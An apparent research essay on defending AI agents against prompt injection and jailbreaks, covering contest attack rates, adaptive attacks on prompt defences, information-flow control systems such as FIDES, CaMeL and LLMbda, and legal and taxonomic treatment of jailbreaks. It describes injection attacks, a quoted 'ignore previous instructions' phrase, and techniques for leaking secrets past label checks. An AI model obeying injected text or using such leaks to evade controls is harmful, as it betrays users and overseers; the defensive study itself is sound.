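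The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

These rates don't translate directly into risks for users. Participants saw the conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for, which real attackers often wouldn't. Most models also ran without their step-by-step reasoning. On the other hand, most scenarios counted an attack as a failure if the agent took the harmful action but mentioned it to the user. Participants also had only one exchange with the agent per attempt, so they couldn't build up an attack over several messages.

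Defences added to a model often look stronger than they are because researchers test them on old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) studied 12 defences against prompt injection or against users trying to get around a provider's rules. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences almost never succeeded. Attacks that Nasr and colleagues adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

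Two of these defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks retrieved text as data so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved text. Standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded over 95% of the time. People in an online contest found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. One attack on sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could help the user. Repeating the user's request does little against this attack, because the model still appears to be working on that request.

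Training against stronger attackers helps. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against another model that generates attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted prompt injection better than earlier OpenAI models in every test, including an automated version of the contest's scenarios. However, *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found that leading models and defences were still vulnerable to an attacking model that learns from its results. Once trained, this attacker also worked on models it had never practised on. The paper also notes that an attacking model that fails every time has no successes to learn from, so a test in which no attacks succeed may mean only that the attacker never began to learn.

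Gray Swan, which runs the public contest, repeated it several times between January and August 2026. Tests of a model alone leave out the filters and permission checks in a finished product. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has since started a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them.

### Why a low success rate is not a guarantee

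If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the contest's highest and lowest rates and to a hypothetical model that is 50 times as resistant as the best one.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Almost 100% |
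| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Real attempts aren't independent. If a model failed every time in one scenario out of 200 and never in the others, its average failure rate would be 0.5%, but repeated attempts in a safe scenario would never succeed. The contest gives little reason to rely on failures being concentrated like this. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies.

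Attempts are also cheap. The contest's $40,000 prize pool works out to less than $5 for each successful attack. A real attacker can send the same email to many people. If 100,000 assistants each read it once and 0.5% follow it, the attacker steers 500 of them.

A detection filter lowers the success rate further, but it must also let legitimate material through. If a company's assistants read a million documents a day and its filter wrongly blocks one in a thousand, staff would lose access to 1,000 legitimate documents every day. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" causes fewer false alarms, but David C warns that attackers have endless ways to rephrase an instruction.

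David C also recommends recording what an assistant does with its tools, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts may reveal them. Recording works best when the attacker has to practise on the victim's system. If the assistant is a commercial product, the attacker can practise on their own account first, and the victim's records will show only the final attempt.

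## Information-flow control: a defence built from two of the properties

An information-flow control system labels every piece of data by secrecy and trust, and blocks only actions that would send data somewhere not permitted under its label. The labels express confidentiality and integrity directly, so the system can stop an attack without recognising it. This is less drastic than removing an assistant's access to a company's files whenever it reads a stranger's email, which keeps the assistant safe from the stranger but prevents it from doing much of its job.

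### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control comes from research on military computers. In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula set out a rule for secrecy, under which information may flow only to places at least as well protected as its source. An officer may read both secret and public papers but may not copy secret text into a public file. In 1977, Kenneth Biba set out a rule for integrity, under which information may flow only to places that require no more trust than the information has. As far as integrity is concerned, a payroll office may post its figures on a public notice board, but it may not use a note from the board to change anyone's salary.

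Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, write the two rules as one condition. Let C be the secrecy level of a piece of data or a destination, and I its level of trust. Data may flow from a source s to a destination d only if

C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(s) ≥ I(d)

Labels need not form a single scale. In 1976, Dorothy Denning arranged them in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join: the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For example, a secrecy label can list the people who may read a document. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both:

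{Ana, Ben, Carla} ⊔ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

An integrity label can list everyone who might have influenced a document. The label on a summary of several documents, called the join of their labels, is then the union of the lists, because anyone who might have influenced one of the documents might have influenced the summary. Many systems use only two confidentiality levels, secret and public, and two integrity levels, trusted and untrusted. Anything derived partly from secret data is then secret, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted.

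### Noninterference

Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, describes what the labels should achieve for a whole program. Changing what is secret must not change what is public. Write x ~ y if two inputs differ only in their secret parts, and use the same sign for outputs. A program P satisfies noninterference if

x ~ y implies P(x) ~ P(y)

The integrity version of noninterference replaces "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted", so changing untrusted inputs must not change trusted outputs. If an assistant's payments count as trusted outputs, no email from a stranger can alter them, however it is worded. Noninterference is stricter than differential privacy, which allows one record to slightly change the probability of a result.

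Schneider's monitor cannot enforce noninterference exactly, but it can enforce a stricter rule. It labels everything that depends on a secret as secret, and halts the program before any of it reaches a public place. To do this, the monitor needs only the labels from the current run. It also halts some harmless programs, such as one that multiplies a secret number by zero and publishes the result.

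### How FIDES works

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply these ideas to agents in a system called FIDES, developed at Microsoft. FIDES adds labels to the usual loop, in which an agent calls tools and adds their results to its conversation with the model:

1. The developer's instructions and the user's request start out trusted and public.
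2. Each tool labels the data it returns. An email, for example, might be untrusted and readable only by its sender and recipients.
3. Whatever the model writes gets the join of the labels of everything it has read, because nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced it.
4. Before each tool call, ordinary code outside the model compares the labels with the tool's policy and blocks the call if they don't satisfy it.

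The defence has two basic policies. The first requires a consequential action, such as a payment, to come from a trusted decision, which means that the model had read nothing untrusted when it issued the request. The second allows data to be sent only if every recipient is an authorized reader of that data. In the team's tests, an email could go out if it satisfied either policy, so a user could have the assistant forward a private message to someone new, but a stranger could not.

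With labels and checks alone, one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the agent can take no further consequential action. To avoid this, FIDES stores any result with a more restrictive label than the conversation's in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the contents when it makes the call, much as a parameterised database query does.

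Some tasks, such as summarising, require a language model to read the hidden text. The main model, called the planner, can pass the variable containing that text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns its answer in another variable. Simon Willison proposed this two-model design in 2023.

In other tasks, the planner itself needs some information from the data. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The planner asks the quarantined model for a yes or no and reads the answer. This lets the senders influence the planner by at most one bit, or log₂ n bits if the answer is a choice among n options. FIDES records the type of an answer in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source while rejecting free text. One bit may be enough to cause an unwanted calendar entry, but it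 cannot convey a new instruction. The planner can also read a variable in full, but doing so makes the conversation untrusted.

### A malicious email, label by label

In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails tells the agent to send the top email in the mailbox to an attacker. Suppose the manager is not yet authorised to read the emails, and the manager's address comes from a trusted source. The table compares FIDES with a basic planner that has the same labels and checks but hides nothing.

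| Step | Basic planner | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Conversation: trusted, public | Conversation: trusted, public |
| The agent asks for the emails | Call: trusted, public. Allowed | Call: trusted, public. Allowed |
| The emails arrive | Emails: untrusted, private | Emails: untrusted, private. Stored in a variable |
| The model continues | Conversation: untrusted, private | Conversation: still trusted, public |
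| The model obeys the malicious email | Call: untrusted, private. Blocked | Does not arise, as the planner never reads the email |
| A model writes the summary | Summary: untrusted, private | Summary: untrusted, private. Stored in a second variable |
| The agent sends the summary | Call: untrusted, private. Blocked | Call and address: trusted, public. Text: untrusted, private. Allowed |

The basic planner is safe but cannot finish the task, because its labels no longer distinguish the user's wishes from the attacker's. FIDES can finish it, because the decision to email the manager came from the user's request alone. The quarantined model may still follow the malicious email's instructions, but it can only write a bad summary, perhaps an empty one. A stricter policy could require the message's text to be trusted as well, but that would block every summary of untrusted emails.

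The protection also depends on which actions the system checks. In EchoLeak, the data left through Copilot's answer to the employee. FIDES normally checks only tool calls and treats answers to the user as harmless. Its design also allows checks on answers, which a company would need if its software automatically fetches links in those answers.

### What enforcement costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, with attacks hidden in the data that the agent reads. By the team's count, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner without checks and 21 against FIDES with its checks turned off. With suitable policies enforced, none succeeded against either planner. The team examined and reclassified three attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring had recorded as successes against FIDES. The scoring sometimes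 counts an attack as successful even when the policy has blocked the tool call.

This result tests the enforcement more than the labels, because the team marked a type of field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A real company wouldn't have that information in advance.

The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four environments.

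| Model | Basic planner, checks off | Basic planner, checks on | FIDES, checks off | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 41.9% | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| o1 | 84.0% | 44.4% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

With checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1, a stronger reasoning model. With checks off, hiding data lowered task completion by only 6.3 points with o1 but by 23.7 points with GPT-4o, largely because GPT-4o used variables and the quarantined model inconsistently. The 6.3-point drop excludes tasks that the policy blocks. When those are included, o1 completed about 23 points fewer tasks using FIDES with checks on than using the unprotected basic planner.

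Some of this loss is intended. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids. In 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the agent must choose its actions based on the data it finds, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

A trusted decision can also be a poor one. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if there had been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions, so the agent judged by dates and amounts, decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

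FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, a weaker property than full noninterference. Explicit secrecy prevents the agent from copying secret data to a public place, but an observer may still infer secrets from the agent's choice of actions. For example, if an agent posts a fixed public notice only when a private email mentions a merger, the notice reveals the merger. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because full noninterference would rule out almost any public action after the agent has read something private.

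### CaMeL and the branch not taken

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from data more strictly. Its planner turns the user's request into a complete program before any outside data arrive. A quarantined model interprets untrusted text while the program runs, and the planner never sees the results. As Girrens and Wang explain, CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, and every tool has its own policy. A payment tool, for example, might accept an account number only from a trusted source. These policies can be more precise than comparing two labels, but someone must write each one correctly.

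Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 67% of tasks with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. No attack succeeded in the runs that finished with policies on. In a test they cite, CaMeL completed 7 of 21 Slack tasks with policies on.

They also found ways to leak secrets despite CaMeL's labels. Suppose a program may not reveal whether an account balance is above some threshold. CaMeL blocks the obvious leak, an email sent only if the balance is high, because the decision to send it depends on a secret. The following program gets around this with two variables, a and b, which both start as true and public.

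| Instruction | If the balance is high | If the balance is low |
|---|---|---|
| If the balance is high, set a to false | a is false and secret | Skipped. a is true and public |
| If a is true, set b to false | Skipped. b is true and public | b is false and public |
| If b is true, send an email | Email sent | No email |

The email reveals the balance's range, yet the label on b is "public" in both columns. CaMeL changes a variable's label only when the program assigns it a value. When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment to b, so b keeps its public label even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. J. S. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974. A planner working for an honest user is unlikely to write such a program, but a guarantee based on labels must hold for any program the planner might write.

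CaMeL can also leak information through the code that starts another attempt when a run fails, because that code does not track labels. Whether the policy stopped a run can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of the secret to the next. Twenty attempts could reveal a balance between zero and a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

Garby and colleagues have a different criticism of FIDES, which is that its deliberate exceptions are hard to audit. When a policy lets through a yes-or-no answer from a restricted source, an auditor cannot tell from that run whether it was the harmless exception the designers intended or a leak.

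### A machine-checked theorem

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value and the conversation with the model carry labels. LLMbda deals with skipped instructions in a known way, by stopping a program that is about to change something public because of something secret. In the example above, this would stop the high-balance run when it tried to set `a` to false. The low-balance run would continue, so an observer who noticed the stop would still learn one bit. Most methods of this kind accept such a leak.

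Language models choose their words partly at random, so the theorem for LLMbda compares probabilities. Take two starting points that differ only in ways a certain observer is not allowed to see. Let μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) be the probabilities that each leads to the observable result q. They may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or stop at a check. The theorem states that a single set of numbers ω(q) exists such that

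μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1

Suppose a program returns "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time with one secret, and the reverse with another. ω must then be at least 0.8 for both results, a total of at least 1.6, so the theorem rules this program out. Suppose instead that one secret gives "yes" half the time and otherwise no result, while the other gives "yes" 30% of the time, "no" 40% and no result 30%. Here ω can be 0.5 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", a total of 0.9, so the theorem permits the program. If every run finishes, the two sets of probabilities must be identical. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average probability of getting no result.

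The proof uses a hypothetical second interpreter that skips any calculation once its label becomes too restrictive for the observer and returns a blank instead. Since it skips everything hidden, it behaves the same from both starting points. It also produces each observable result at least as often as the real interpreter, so its probabilities can serve as ω. The proof assistant Lean has checked the whole argument. The interpreter that runs the agents is the same Lean program that the theorem describes, and the theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during a run.

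Agents sometimes need to act on outside data to complete a task, so LLMbda has an "endorse" instruction that relabels untrusted data as trusted. Another theorem shows that endorsing data cannot be used to leak secrets. However, endorsing data can let an attacker influence trusted actions.

The group used LLMbda to build an agent called Randori. Randori writes a plan, practises it in an artificial world until it works, then runs it on the real data. This avoids CaMeL's unlabelled retry loop. Any endorsement is part of the plan, so the planner chooses it before outside data can influence the choice. The table shows the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that each system completed when there was no attack.

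| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, checks on | 75% | 65% |
| CaMeL, checks off | 67% | 71% |
| CaMeL, checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Each system attempted only 16 tasks, three times each, so the margins of error are about 20 points or more. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and part of its advantage comes from endorsement. Without endorsement, Randori's result with MiMo-v2.5 fell to 54%.

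With three models and nine attacks on each task, Randori resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In two thirds of the runs this was easy, because the attack needed a tool that a plan for the user's task would never call, and the labels mattered in the remaining 423.

Both failures occurred with GPT-5.2, on the same task and under the same attack. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent endorsed the contents and paid the attacker. Without endorsement, the checks block this attack but would also block the genuine payment. The user had, in effect, let whoever could edit the file decide who got paid, and no label can distinguish a genuine request from a forged one when both come from the same file. CaMeL's original evaluation had a failure of the same kind.

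### Who assigns the labels

The guarantees hold only if the labels are right. The sender and recipients of an email give a reasonable list of its readers, although somebody may have shared it more widely. Files on a computer are harder to label, and a single command can start a script that reads hundreds of them. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) extends information-flow control to an agent's command line. The system tracks which files a command opens and which websites it contacts, and joins their labels as the command runs, instead of trying to predict what the command will do. It keeps any changes to files in a temporary layer until the command has finished and the policy has allowed them. It checks network requests before they leave, because they can't be undone. Even a request to read a web page counts as sending data, because the page's address can contain data.

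Flowsh also stores labels with files, so an untrusted download is still untrusted in a later session. Files without a label get a default one. Websites are a weak point, because everything from one site gets the same label. On GitHub, where anyone can publish code, a well-known project and a malicious one would be equally trusted.

SPA, the system by Girrens and Wang, does something similar for an agent's memory. In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, and on Tuesday to pay it. An attacker has put their own account number in the invoice. On Tuesday, SPA's planner receives only a description of the saved invoice. When the plan retrieves the account number, its "untrusted" label comes back with it, and a payment tool that requires trusted input rejects it.

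Labelling every tool in advance takes a lot of work. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets a company start with unlabelled tools, whose results count as unknown. The agent can work with such data until an action depends on the missing label. The system then blocks the action unless an approved procedure supplies the label, within limits fixed beforehand. This spreads the labelling work out, but the company still has to trust the procedure.

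### Too many blocked actions

Strict enforcement still prevents much legitimate work. SPA checks a complete plan, including both sides of every condition, before running any of it. On AgentDojo, information-flow control reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%, mostly because plans used untrusted data in actions that required trusted input. Without it, attacks succeeded in only 0.4% of runs, because SPA's planner never sees tool results. Across 949 attack runs, the checks therefore stopped four attacks that would have succeeded, but they also almost halved the number of tasks completed. These results probably understate the benefit of the checks. Girrens and Wang note that the attacks they used were a weak test of the delayed kind that SPA is meant to prevent, and stronger attacks might get past the planning stage more often.

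Other recent systems lose less usefulness by giving the agent an alternative when the policy blocks an action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES. Prudentia gives its planner information about the labels and policies, so that the planner can avoid reading untrusted text unnecessarily. With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, it needed 19 human decisions over all the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 37, although FIDES completed slightly more tasks.

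When an action is blocked, APPA lets the agent recover by completing a missing step, asking for approval of one exact action, or opening a temporary branch in which to read untrusted material. The branch starts with the labels of the main conversation, which stay unchanged if the agent discards the branch. The branch can also return a result in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity level.

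APPA completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model, the instructions and which of two benchmarks was used. No attacks succeeded in 1,320 runs. With one model, APPA completed 88% of a set of corporate tasks. Without the suggested remedies it completed 35%, and without branches 56.5%, still with no successful attacks. APPA did much better than two versions of FIDES on these tasks, but Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that the policies they gave FIDES left out several rules the tasks tested.

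Flowsh reduces how often an agent has to ask for permission. Kim and colleagues compared it with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office-type work and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of command-line tasks, but its task completion rate was 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. In tests with no approvals, no attack succeeded, even when the attackers fully controlled what the model wrote after the injection.

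### Who may relax them

Most of these systems let somebody override a label, and an attacker can try to influence that decision. Prudentia, for example, can ask the user to endorse untrusted data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once and let the agent carry out all ten, whereas FIDES would need ten approvals. But if the email also contains an eleventh, malicious job that the user overlooks, the endorsement covers that too.

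By contrast, APPA ties each approval to one exact action, which the agent cannot change or repeat. An attacker therefore gains less from a mistaken approval, but people may have to make more decisions, and they don't always make them carefully. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of its requests for permission and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. An information-flow system can at least ask only about actions that break a rule, and show the user which private data would leave and where it would go.

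Costa and colleagues mention that a system might relabel a document as trusted without human involvement, after a classifier finds no injected instructions in it. The guarantee would then be no more reliable than the classifier.

### Wrong text and wasted work

An integrity label records who could have influenced a piece of data, not whether the data is true. In one AgentDojo attack, hidden text makes the agent tell the user that a particular hotel is gorgeous and worth a visit. FIDES does not prevent this, because the agent takes no forbidden action and reveals nothing private. The recommendation does carry an "untrusted" label, which the program could show to the user. Fixed formats have the same limitation. A branch in APPA that may return only "low", "medium" or "high" can still return the wrong one if an attacker has influenced it.

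Neither kind of label protects availability. Costa and colleagues list higher running costs among an attacker's possible aims, but their two policies govern only where data may go and who may decide on an action. If a web page contains one of the puzzles that make reasoning models generate excessive tokens, FIDES can hide the page from the planner, but a quarantined model that has to summarise the page will still read the puzzle. That model may generate thousands of tokens in response, even if every label is correct. The theorem for LLMbda doesn't protect availability either, because it allows untrusted data to affect whether a run finishes.

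The checks can help an attacker who only wants to disrupt someone's work. With a basic planner, one untrusted email in the conversation blocks every later payment, even if the model ignores its contents. Hiding data in variables or reading it in a separate branch makes this attack harder.

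## Jailbreaks, and whether three properties are enough

An information-flow system such as FIDES treats the user's request as trusted and guards it against everyone else's text, so it helps little when the user is the attacker. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its provider has tried to prevent, such as a phishing message in the name of a real bank. The user reads only their own conversation, no private data leaks, and other customers get the same service as before. The people harmed are the recipients of the phishing message, who may have no account with the provider and had no say in its rules.

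Vassilev and colleagues call jailbreaks a kind of direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's main user. Some other direct attacks are easy to classify. A user who extracts private text that the developer gave the model violates confidentiality, and one who makes an agent run unauthorized database commands violates integrity. An attack that produces only forbidden text is harder to classify.

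### The case for integrity

Jailbreaks don't fit under availability, because the user gets more from the service than the provider meant to offer and nobody else gets less. Some fit under confidentiality. US law defines it as preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure, and a provider that stops its model from explaining how to make a nerve agent is restricting disclosure. But a jailbreak asking for a phishing message doesn't fit, because the message didn't exist until the model wrote it, so nobody was keeping it secret.

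Integrity fits better. Papernot and colleagues define attacks on integrity as those that induce outputs of the attacker's choosing, which describes every successful jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues' definition for generative models, which write text or make images, is that the attacker forces the system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that serves the attacker's objectives. That also fits, because a provider that trains a model to refuse certain requests intends it to refuse them. Users have authority to steer a chatbot with prompts, but only within limits the provider sets. On this view, a jailbreak is the same violation as an instruction hidden in a web page, except that the user writes it.

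This view has two difficulties. First, Siva Kumar and colleagues define integrity as the assurance that only authorized parties can modify the system, and a jailbreaker modifies nothing. Second, most of the integrity violations described so far misled someone who relied on the output, like the recruiter whose model recommended the wrong applicant. Vassilev and colleagues likewise say that integrity violations are dangerous because attackers can exploit the trust users place in a system. A jailbreaker is not misled, because they get exactly what they asked for.

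When a model mislabels a road sign, the danger comes from the error, but instructions for making a weapon are more dangerous if they are correct. A defence that makes a model's answers more reliable would therefore help the jailbreaker as well as the recruiter.

### NIST's fourth category

In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues put jailbreaks in a separate category called misuse enablement. The attacker's goal is to "deliberately circumvent technical restrictions" the system's owner has placed on its use, such as those meant to prevent outputs that could harm others. These restrictions include the developer's written instructions to the model and training based on human ratings. They argue that attackers use similar techniques against different models and for different kinds of misuse, so a taxonomy can cover these attacks without listing what each provider forbids.

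GovCIO Media's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats* had already described a similar idea, "abuse attacks" specific to generative AI, in which an attacker repurposes a system's intended use.

The 2025 definition covers both more and less than harmful use:

| Case | Misuse enablement? | Harm to others? |
|---|---|---|
| A user gets past a chatbot's refusals and obtains a phishing message | Yes | Likely |
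| A user asks a model without safeguards for the same message | No, as there is no restriction to get round | Likely |
| A user gets a shop's chatbot, told to discuss only orders, to write a poem | Yes | No |
| Someone retrains a downloaded model so that it stops refusing | Yes | Depends on what they do with it |

The first two cases may harm the same people in the same way, and only the provider's precautions differ. As with the spam filter, whether an output counts as a violation depends on the operator's policy. In the last case, the model's licence may allow people to change its parameters. The change would then be authorized, so it would not be an integrity violation as Siva Kumar and colleagues define it, although it removes the provider's safeguards.

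Misuse enablement describes an attacker's goal, so it can overlap with the other categories. Vassilev and colleagues mention poisoning training data so that a particular word works as a jailbreak on any request. The poisoning violates the integrity of the training data, and anyone who knows the word can then misuse the model. The index to the taxonomy also lists "misaligned outputs" under integrity, which a reader could easily take to include what a jailbreak produces.

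### Three taxonomies compared

All three taxonomies treat an altered image that gets a wrong label as an integrity violation, but they classify the following attacks differently. The jailbreak entries in the first two columns are inferred from the definitions, since both documents predate modern chatbots.

| Attack | Papernot and colleagues (2016) | Siva Kumar and colleagues (2019) | Vassilev and colleagues (2025) |
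|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning that ruins a model for everyone | Availability, by methods also used against integrity | Integrity | Availability |
| Membership inference | Privacy | Confidentiality | Privacy |
| Copying a model through queries | Confidentiality or privacy | Confidentiality | Privacy |
| Jailbreak | Integrity | Integrity, perhaps with availability | Misuse enablement |

The papers disagree about poisoning because they classify it by different stages of the attack. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify all poisoning by what the attacker contaminates, even when its effect resembles denial of service. Vassilev and colleagues classify it by what users lose. Papernot and colleagues would probably see little dispute here, since they observe that attacks on integrity and availability are closely related in goal and method.

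Papernot and colleagues add privacy to the classical three properties as a fourth. They use "confidentiality" for a model that is valuable intellectual property and "privacy" for patients' records, but they say the two kinds of attack are closely related and list both under privacy in their summary of attacks. Vassilev and colleagues also use "privacy" for both because most researchers in the field do, though they acknowledge that "confidentiality" is the usual term in computer security. Using one heading for both can mislead someone looking for a defence, because differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about one patient's record but, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, guarantees nothing against model extraction.

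The nearest thing to a jailbreak in the 2019 catalogue is reprogramming, in which a specially made query makes a system do a task its creator never intended. In the cited experiment, researchers got an image classifier to count squares. They also imagined someone using a photo service's classifier to solve CAPTCHAs and open accounts for sending spam. The harm falls on third parties, as in a jailbreak. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify reprogramming under integrity and availability, and find no violation of access rules.

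Neither earlier taxonomy had an obvious place for harm to the public. Papernot and colleagues exclude the effects of AI on safety in society from their scope. Siva Kumar and colleagues list "safety of the system" as compromised only in failures without an attacker, such as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase. A jailbreak involves both a deliberate attacker and an unsafe output.

Vassilev and colleagues published a public draft of a new edition of the NIST taxonomy on November 9, 2026, with comments due by December 18. In its announcement, NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. It now refers to "SI", for super intelligence, instead of AI. The March 2025 edition remains the final version until NIST adopts the draft.

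Every class of attack in the 2025 index has an identifying number, and Vassilev has presented the index as a way for companies to build products that check compliance. Jailbreaks share the number 018 with other prompt injection attacks. The index lists that number under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, so a security team that records only the number will not know what the attacker was trying to do.

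NIST also distinguishes attacks from misuse in its work on incidents. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants. The report covers cybersecurity attacks on these systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. It lists clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. After a jailbreak, the system's users may have nothing to report, and the people harmed may not know that a model was involved.

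### What companies pay researchers to find

Many companies reward outsiders who report security flaws. Their rules determine whether a jailbreak counts as one.

When Google opened a reward programme for its AI products in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report them through the products themselves. It argued that rewards for single flaws are a poor fit for problems with a model's content, because fixing those problems takes long-term work across many reports. But the programme pays for attacks that change a victim's account or send out their data, including those that begin with a hidden instruction. Microsoft's rules for its Copilot assistants similarly exclude prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker.

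OpenAI's security programme, which began in 2023, also excludes jailbreaks unless they lead to a separate security flaw. In March 2026 the company opened a safety programme that rewards reports of injections by third parties, provided the injections hijack a victim's agent at least half the time. An injection that works on 0.5% of attempts would not qualify, even if an attacker could send it to a very large number of people. The safety programme also excluded general jailbreaks.

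OpenAI makes exceptions for the most dangerous subjects. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak (one that works on a range of forbidden questions) that got a model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks. Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks through a programme separate from the one for ordinary security flaws. It offered up to $15,000 in 2024 and up to $25,000 in 2025, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

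These rules mostly follow the distinction between integrity and misuse. The victim of an injection is one of the company's own customers, and engineers can often fix the problem by changing the product around the model, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak. Jailbreaks have no such victim and rarely have a single fix, and the companies pay for them mainly when they could contribute to mass casualties. A researcher who finds a reliable way to make a model write ordinary phishing messages may therefore earn nothing, even if many people could lose money to them.

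### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and AI safety components in some regulated products. Where appropriate, their defences must cover poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, confidentiality attacks, flaws in the model, and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

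The wording describes most attacks in the three classical categories. A hidden instruction in a CV comes from an outsider who wants to alter the system's output, and a sponge example alters its performance. A jailbreak fits less well because the attacker is usually an authorized user rather than an unauthorized third party, and a detailed answer to a forbidden question is a mistake only in that the provider didn't want the model to give it. A general chatbot may also not be a high-risk system.

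Article 15 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone this to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attack, assess and reduce serious risks to the public, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. These providers must therefore take jailbreaks seriously as a risk to society, whether or not jailbreaks count as security violations.

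### Whether tricking a model is hacking

In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) asked how the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 applies to attacks on machine learning. They considered imagined cases, including someone who alters a stop sign to fool cars and a shoplifter who uses make-up to defeat face recognition. They concluded that it is unclear which attacks the law covers. It may miss serious attacks that involve no break-in, and a broad reading could make criminals of researchers or of people who only want to avoid surveillance.

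One part of the Act prohibits access without authorization, or beyond what the user is authorized to do. A customer who jailbreaks a chatbot has permission to use it. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court asked whether a person may enter a given part of a computer, and compared this to a gate being up or down. It left open whether a contract can count as a gate or only a technical barrier can. A prosecutor might argue that a model's refusal is a technical barrier. The defence could reply that the refusal did not block entry to any part of the computer, since the user obtained newly written text and not a stored file.

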